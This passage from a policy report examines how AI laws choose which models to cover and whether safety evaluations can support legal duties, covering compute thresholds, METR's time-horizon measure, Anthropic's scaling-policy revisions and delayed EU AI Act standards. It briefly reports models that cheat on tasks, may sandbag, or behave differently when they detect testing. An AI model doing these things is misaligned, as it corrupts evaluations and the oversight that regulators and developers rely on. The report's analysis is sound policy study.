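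Still, among general models built at about the same time with similar methods, more training compute usually brings more ability, which is why companies pay for the compute. The relationship is weakest for specialised models, for models that learn from better ones, and, because methods improve, for models built several years apart.

### The defence of a rough filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against relying on training compute alone and concludes that it may work best as a cheap initial filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* also calls compute a useful pre-screen.

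The AI Act has remedies for models that its filter wrongly catches and for those it misses. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on good safeguards to make this case, because they don't remove the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

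The first remedy may soon become hard to administer. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise, while the threshold for the presumption stays at 10²⁵. A model just above the threshold in late 2026 is far behind the most advanced ones, so its provider should have a good argument for an exemption. But the Act treats such exemptions as exceptional, and if tens of providers apply, officials will have to review individually models that a higher threshold would exclude automatically.

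*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because they may miss unknown risks, but would use them to adjust the compute threshold over time. For example, officials could test models of different sizes to see how much computing it now takes to reach a worrying level of ability. Even imperfect tests can improve on a threshold from 2023.

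### Other ways to choose whom a law covers

| Trigger | What it measures | Can a developer know before training? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing used to build the model | Yes, roughly | Specialised and distilled models; computation during use |
| Capability threshold | What the model does in tests | No, only forecast | Abilities nobody tested for |
| Annex XIII criteria | A mixture, weighed by the Commission | No | Models the Commission overlooks |
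| Number of users | Reach | No | Unreleased models; downloaded copies |
| Company revenue or spending | Size of the developer | Yes | Capable models from small developers |

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. It comes closest to what lawmakers care about, and leading developers already use such thresholds in their own safety policies. Capability is also the legal criterion in the AI Act, where the compute figure only creates a presumption about it. But somebody has to test every model to find out which ones the law covers, and the tests are uncertain. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act's category of systemic risk is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for what nobody knows about these models.

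Capability works better for deciding when to take a severe measure against a model that a simpler rule already covers. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which TechSpot described in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), follows this pattern. The government could block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge. Contesting the evidence in court is reasonable for a few models but would be impossible for thousands.

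Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria for designating a model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute (or stand-ins for it, such as cost and energy use), the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and evaluations, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The Annex sets no weights for these criteria and no threshold for designation. The Commission could use them to designate a distilled model with excellent test results, but no company can work out in advance whether it will. The Act reduces this unfairness by starting the extra duties only when the Commission informs the provider.

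User numbers measure reach. Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as fraud or bias, but less sense for rare catastrophes. Evo has few users, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released to anyone. No one can reliably count the users of a model that people download and run themselves.

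### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 to regulate large developers as companies, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. Such a trigger wouldn't become outdated when training methods change, and a rule for the whole company would also cover the models it uses only internally. But a company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers generic developer-level thresholds undesirable for now.

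Under a revenue test, a company with nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model without having any duties under the law. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has this flaw, since even its basic category covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. California and New York use revenue only to select the large developers that get additional duties.

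Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act deals with the loophole by using compute to identify models and money to determine how much their developers must do. Any developer that crosses the compute threshold would have to meet the transparency and incident-reporting duties from that day, whatever its revenue. Further tiers depend on money, and a separate test counts spending on AI development however the company books it. The top tier, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion, would cover about five companies. Those companies would have to hire a licensed outside verifier.

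### Has poor measurement stopped anyone?

No legislature that wanted a law on frontier AI seems to have given it up for lack of a better way to decide which models to cover. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 comes closest, since he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but has much lighter duties and puts less burden on smaller companies. In July 2025 a committee had added a revenue test of $100 million to the bill, to protect startups according to the *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025), and the final law raised it to $500 million.

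The debate in Washington is about where to set the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026 for treating models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Leading models are near 10²⁷, so the threshold is low for a bill about the frontier. But Congress could meet his objection by raising it or adding a revenue floor, and neither needs new science. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. It doesn't mention lowering them, so the official might have no quick way to respond if much smaller models became dangerous.

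Europe has failed to update its threshold more because of the Commission's choices than because of limits in measurement. The Commission had the legal power to raise the threshold, only had to change one number, and had two large member states asking for it. The Commission may have hesitated because raising the threshold exempts some models from their duties, and no trusted capability test shows which of them are harmless. But it could still designate any that proved dangerous.

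A missing tool is most likely to hold lawmakers back when they try to regulate the computation a model uses to answer requests. According to *Beyond Training*, even the most detailed technical defence of the EU threshold treats enforcement for this computation as an open problem. A developer can estimate the computation for a training run once, before it starts, but the computation spent on answers varies with each user and request. Lawmakers can still regulate some of this use by placing duties on the company. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

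## Can tests of AI models support a legal duty?

A law can use training compute or revenue to decide which developers it covers, but officials still have to find out how dangerous each model is. Article 55 of the AI Act and the approval bills in Congress both rely on evaluations for this, but they need different evidence from them. Evidence that a model is dangerous can justify blocking it, but approval requires evidence that it is safe enough, which is much harder to get because a test that finds no danger may have missed one.

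### What a test result has to establish

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe how developers usually test for dangerous abilities. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm and design a stand-in task for each one. To learn whether a model could attack a company, for example, they might ask it to break into a practice network. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds safeguards. If it fails, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

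A model that fails on the practice network might still get into a real company by tricking an employee. Failing a stand-in test is reassuring only if any model that could do the real thing would also pass the test. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can sometimes solve this problem of validity when the worry is a human criminal, because experts understand criminals' methods. They see no way to solve it for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would think of.

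A legal test also has to be repeatable, as the Sixth Circuit insisted with crash-test dummies. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* lists reasons why two evaluations of the same model can disagree. The testers may use a slightly different version of the model, different software around it, different prompts, or a different "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. Even with identical settings, a language model may answer the same question differently. Testers can manage this randomness by running many trials and reporting the spread. Manheim's more serious complaint is that many companies don't publish enough detail for anyone else to repeat the test.

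The test also has to cover real use, including long conversations, people trying to cause trouble, and access to other software. Stanovsky and colleagues doubt that testers can extend a score to cases they didn't try, because no causal theory connects the two. The regulator also needs a known margin of error, which simple arithmetic can provide for some purposes.

### Three million trials

Suppose testers run a model n times and it never does the harmful thing they are looking for. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

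(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

So a clean record in n trials shows that the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, testers need about 4.7 million trials. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still produce 1,000 failures daily at a rate of one in a million.

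For short questions that a computer can mark, three million trials are affordable, but they also have to be different from one another. Testers who ask 3,000 questions 1,000 times each have three million answers, but the answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of times each question is asked and r measures how similar the answers to the same question are. Even with an r of 0.1, the three million answers count as only about 30,000 independent ones, which brings the bound back to roughly 1 in 10,000.

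Long tasks are harder to test. Running a one-hour task three million times takes 342 years in total. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, but someone still has to write enough different tasks.

The formula also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people will ask. An attacker instead keeps rewording a request until one version works, and testers can't estimate from a random sample how long that will take. They can imitate an attacker by searching for the worst prompts, but that search doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

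A regulator could set a numerical limit today on common, moderate harms, such as wrong drug doses from a chatbot, and enforce it with existing testing methods. Those methods will not provide enough evidence for rare catastrophes, because the tolerable rate is far below one in a million and the user may be hostile.

### Tests that underestimate a model

Many safety tests check whether a model *can* do something, not how often it does. One success shows that it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Evaluators call the work of getting the best performance out of a model "elicitation". In an October 2024 review of its first year of formal testing, available on its policy page (2026), Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought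 the risk that it had greatly underestimated the models' abilities was low.

Outside testers have less time to test a model well. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over ten business days, to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The results are useful evidence, but a regulator could hardly base a licence on them.

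A model might also perform badly on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and turned up many cases of cheating on the tasks. METR then asked OpenAI to complete a checklist on whether the results could be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, but OpenAI was answering questions about its own model.

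A related problem is that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. When a model behaves differently under test, more trials don't help, because they all measure its behavior under test.

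Regulators have dealt before with a product that behaves differently when tested. In 2015 American authorities found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it. The European Union responded by measuring emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor models after release. Regulators can learn a good deal about ordinary use this way, but too late to help them decide whether to allow the release.

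### Tests that models have outgrown

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR finds out how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A legislature might like this measure because it gives one number in familiar units, but it has become less precise as models have improved.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, that was too few to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the model, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set was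 nearly "saturated", meaning that the model could do almost everything in it. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, regulators could not have told from this estimate whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in November with that uncertainty included. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the human times were wrong by about as much as one person's speed differs from another's, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon might really be 5 or 28 hours.

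The same proportional increase in time horizon also represents different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

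METR published a new set of harder tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", according to the paper's full title, partly because testing them takes so much expert time. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, and at the current rate of improvement the tasks might be too easy within a few months.

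The other reason is that the abilities METR most wants to measure can't be scored against an answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving at judgement tasks too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. It also reports METR's caveats that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates and that the set contains few judgement tasks.

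Good scores on checkable tasks can also exaggerate what a model does in practice. The investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. According to Faisal, the companies' figures were 16 and 9 minutes, which puts the extrapolations at about nine and six hours. Naam's extrapolations go beyond what METR measured, and an employee's request is often vaguer than a test task, so some of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. Still, anyone setting a threshold should know that test scores can overstate or understate what a model does in practice.

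The tests are probably most trustworthy for dangers that resemble tasks with checkable results. Testers can mark a hacking test automatically, because a program either gets into a computer or doesn't. They can't do the same for whether a model could run a research laboratory, or talk a frightened novice through months of laboratory work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts from over 30 countries contributed, similarly warned in February that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*). The report calls the difference between benchmark results and real-world usefulness or risk an "evaluation gap". Developers also can't be sure that today's safeguards will work on more capable systems. Together, these gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment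 can confidently claim" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

### What Europe's code asks for instead

Under Article 55, providers are supposed to use standardised protocols, but the Commission hasn't asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. The code of practice published in July 2025 takes the place of such standards for the companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused.

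The code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It doesn't prescribe tests for these risks, but it sets conditions for the tests that companies choose. The tests must be scientifically rigorous, which the code explains in terms of validity and reproducibility. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and in a way that reduces the chance that the model deceives them. The company must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless it searches and can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough.

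Each signatory then defines its own risk levels and says in advance which it will accept. It must leave a safety margin for the weaknesses of its tests. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning.

The code therefore asks for validity, repeatability and some coverage, and lets the company set the margin. The Commission can fine providers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can check whether a company hired outside evaluators, recorded its settings, and followed its own criteria. They would find it much harder to prove that a margin was too small, because they would need a better estimate of the risk than the company has.

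Barnett and Thiergart propose a stricter version. Developers would have to publish and justify every assumption behind their tests, outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate. The advantage is that an unproved assumption would count against release, whereas the code's wording leaves room for argument. But Barnett and Thiergart think several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, including that testers have drawn out everything a model could do on its own. For a sufficiently capable model, their rule would amount to a ban until the science improves. Some people would welcome that, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they wrote the paper, has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A legislature that adopted the rule should say openly that it would have this effect.

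### When a company's own thresholds could not be settled

Companies have already tried applying rules of this kind to themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of "if-then" commitments under which the company would have to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the levels it had set in advance proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed it.

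In biology, for example, Anthropic's models came to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so the tests no longer supported an argument that the risk was low. They didn't show that the risk was high either, since a model can know a lot of biology without being able to help a novice complete the practical work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

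Despite this doubt, Anthropic began applying the stricter safeguards in May 2025. They included classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous content. Two months later, OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological risk to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's policy leaves some room for error by using early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the dangerous level.

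Anthropic could take this precaution because the safeguards existed and, it says, could be applied at reasonable cost. At the next levels, one security standard, meant to stop theft by the most capable governments, is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites. A company that applied the same precaution there would have to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic instead divided its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in two. One part lists the measures Anthropic intends to take whatever others do. The other presents a fuller table of capability thresholds and matching safeguards as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic's new "roadmap" contains public goals that don't bind it.

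OpenAI had already loosened its policy in another way. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says it thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

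The most telling case is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February the company wrote that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In April it revised the policy to make clear that it meant a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that the report's own figures implied 1.97.

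METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's broader assessment in October put the acceleration at a factor of about two, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

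An inspector can fail a car that stops in 71 metres instead of 70 because a tape measure is accurate to the centimetre. The same inspector couldn't enforce a threshold of 2 when the estimate is 1.97 and the true value might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Relying on expectations is a sensible way to deal with slow measurements, but it replaces a test with the company's own forecast, and outsiders can't see enough of the evidence to check that forecast.

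Anthropic made the announcement in a filing for its stock market launch. Zinner found no separate notice of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law requires companies to describe their risks, and that requirement seems to have prompted the disclosure even though there was no agreed test of acceleration.

### Can a bad test still rule a model out?

Many evaluators accept these limits and still want the tests. Manheim warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. Policymakers who ignore them will decide on hunches, and even a poor test gives some information to someone who knows what it measured. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can justify stopping a release even though they can't establish that one is safe. If a model has broken into a well-defended practice network, we know it can do so without calculating a margin of error. Evaluations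 therefore support a law that lets the government block dangerous models much better than they support one that requires approval before release.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Machine Herald (2026), several developers added safeguards in 2025 after testing "could not rule out" that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The tests changed what companies did sooner than a search for certainty would have, though they didn't stop any of those releases. They led to safeguards because a rule treated doubt as a reason to act. Under a law that allowed officials to intervene only after proof of danger, the same results would not have required any action.

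OpenAI paused some work on Astra after the model reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks, which is a better example of a test that stopped work. That test also concerned hacking, where testers can check directly whether the model succeeded. The reply is therefore sound for dangers that testers can watch a model demonstrate, and weaker for those where a demonstration would take months or be illegal or unsafe.

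Positive results need checking too. METR found that GPT-5 cheated on some tasks, which shows that a model may appear to succeed without having the ability being tested. Manheim points out that later models have also often seen old test questions, or the answers, during training. These errors are easier to find than a hidden ability, because someone can inspect the apparent success.

A law that imposes duties only after a positive test result also gives developers a reason not to look very hard. A company that tests briefly, with weak elicitation, will find less and so have fewer duties. The obvious remedy is to regulate how much effort developers put into testing. The European code does this on paper through its requirements on elicitation and outside evaluators. Testers stationed inside the companies may work better, since they can see what the developer chose not to try.

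Legislators also have to say what happens when a test result is unclear, as it now usually is for the most capable models. They can require a particular safeguard whenever a developer can't rule out a danger, which works well if the safeguard exists and costs little, as the classifiers did. If it doesn't exist, the developer can only stop or carry on, and will choose for itself unless the law says which. Better tests would remove only one of the three reasons Anthropic gave for restructuring its policy in February, the ambiguity of test results. The other two were a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that no company could manage alone.

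## What happened when European duties fell due before the standards

When the European standards for high-risk AI systems ran late, the EU had to amend a law, whereas Anthropic could revise its own policy when its tests fell short. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the high-risk duties would have begun. This is the clearest case so far of missing tools holding up a regulator, although standards were not the only thing missing.

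### Two missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas by April 2025. The AI Act was still a proposal, and its final text came more than a year later. Work on some of the standards started late. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that a project on quality management was adopted only in September 2024, 16 months into the 23-month period. That month CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of "significant delays".

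In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. In April 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

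The Commission then issued a revised request. Article 1 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for the standards "by 31 August 2025", ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, also gives August 2025. Slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), which a working party of national officials received in September 2025, wrongly give August 2026. CEN-CENELEC had already said publicly that the standards would take until 2026, so nobody can have expected them to meet the 2025 deadline.

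In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before the full working groups commented on them. Normally, national bodies comment and vote on a draft in a public enquiry, then hold a second, formal vote. The boards decided to skip the second vote if the first was positive, and to deal with the enquiry comments in the next edition. They hoped to have the standards by the end of 2026.

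These measures saved time by giving up some of the consensus the system depends on. Some committee experts objected, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the chair drew up a plan intended to address their concerns.

### The first finished standard

The quality management standard, EN 18286, came first. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers that follow it are now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the AI Act.

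Article 17 covers how a company is run. A provider must have written procedures for designing and testing its systems, managing data, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must decide who is responsible for each. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. An auditor can check all this without measuring a model. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell a hiring system that discriminates, because the presumption of conformity doesn't cover the Act's requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight.

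An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, but the Commission judged it unsuitable because its purpose and its meaning of "risk" were different. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to itself, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. This was a good reason to write a new standard, but it meant Europe spent two years on a subject that needed no scientific research.

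The other standards were still in development in October. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, dataset quality, computer vision accuracy, and conformity assessment. The risk management draft is among the more advanced.

| Step | Quality management (EN 18286) | Risk management (draft EN 18228) |
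|---|---|---|
| Project started | By September 2024 | April 2024 |
| Public enquiry ended | 22 January 2026 | 11 November 2026 (in Germany) |
| Adopted | 12 July 2026 | Not yet |
| Cited in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Not yet |

The risk management dates come from DIN (2026), Germany's standards body. EN 18286 took 265 days to go from the end of its enquiry to citation. At that speed, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in early August 2027, if the vote is positive and the Commission accepts the text. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires before then, on 28 February 2027, so it will probably have to extend the request.

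### The new dates and the rejected alternative

Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union justifies the delay mainly on the grounds that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. It adds that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs more than it was worth.

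The Commission originally proposed, in November 2025, that the duties start only after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies would then have had six months to comply for the listed areas and twelve for regulated products. This was close to the sunrise clause that Dickinson and Frazier recommend. The proposal also set two final dates, after which the duties would apply whether or not the tools existed, and the EU eventually adopted those dates.

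The Council and the Parliament both rejected the conditional start and chose fixed dates, adopting the proposal's final dates as the starting dates. Officials can no longer hold the duties back by declining to confirm that the tools are ready, but under the proposal those dates already prevented an endless wait. The EU gained certainty and gave up the possibility of an earlier start.

### What each design rewards

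Companies send many of the experts who write the standards. Under the conditional start, slow drafting would have postponed those companies' duties, up to the final dates. This would have weakened the companies' interest in finishing the standards, even if no one stalled deliberately.

In theory, a fixed date gives everyone who sells a high-risk system a reason to want the standards finished. If the standards aren't ready in December 2027, companies will face the same duties without the presumption of conformity, and will have to work out for themselves how to show compliance. But the original Act also had a fixed date, and the EU moved it after the standards ran late.

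Companies will remember that when they decide how early to prepare. Let E be the cost of preparing in good time, R the higher cost of doing it in a rush, and q the probability that the date holds. If a company that waits has to pay only when the date holds, waiting is cheaper if

q × R < E

Suppose preparing early costs a company €300,000 and rushing costs €400,000. The company should wait if it thinks the date has less than a 75 percent chance of holding. Before the postponement, many companies might have put that chance at 90 percent. After one postponement, with nine of the ten areas still without a standard, some will put it lower. The companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money that their competitors could keep for another 16 months.

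Under the conditional start, a company would have had more confidence in the tools but less notice of when the rules would start to apply. Six months is a short time for a business to document its training data and redesign how staff supervise a system, particularly if the standards have only just appeared.

The Act's grace period adds another incentive. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The amendment clarified this existing rule. The later date gives companies 16 more months to bring products to market under the exemption. Software that changes often will lose the exemption sooner than a device with a fixed design.

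### Why the standards were late

The Commission's revised request calls the subject "technically complex and novel", and parts of it are. In November 2025 the committee had no working draft on dataset quality or bias management, two areas where experts still disagree about what to measure. The risk management draft avoids one of the hardest questions. According to DIN, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any acceptable levels. The committee has in effect decided that it can write a useful standard without a numerical limit, much as the JRC expected.

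But technical difficulty explains the order in which the standards are arriving better than it explains why they are all late. The quality management standard needed no new measurement and still missed the original deadline by 15 months. The problems officials found in February 2025 also seem more editorial than scientific.

Much of the delay comes from how the committee works. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries attended a meeting in May 2025, and that over 1,000 more were in national groups. The experts have to reach consensus, and many were new to writing standards, according to the Council slides. In 2024 the committee also declined to develop two of the main standards jointly with the international bodies because of "the specificities of the European context". That decision may have been right,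 for the same reasons that made ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, but it left Europe with more to write.

National governments were late too. The Act gave them until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it, and the EU acknowledges in its recitals that many of the necessary arrangements were not in place. Without these authorities, companies would have had nobody to ask and little reason to fear inspection. The Commission was due to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) described them as still a draft in June. Neither task depended on better AI testing. The governments that were slow to appoint regulators also make up the Council, which agreed to the postponement.

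The Commission also had a substitute for the standards and did not use it. Article 41 of the Act lets it write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and these carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. When the Ombudsman asked about this in September 2025, the Commission said it was "concerned by the delay" but was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps issue guidance. Yet the recitals of the 2026 amendment list the delayed availability of common specifications as one reason for moving the dates. Writing them would have been hard, since officials would have faced the same technical questions with less expertise, but a small set on logging or documentation was surely possible.

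### The politics of competitiveness

The amendment was part of a campaign to simplify EU law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that much of the language around it was about "burden reduction" and protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and considers the changes cosmetic, a way for the EU to buy time. Critics who want stricter rules could agree with that description of the delay but draw the opposite conclusion.

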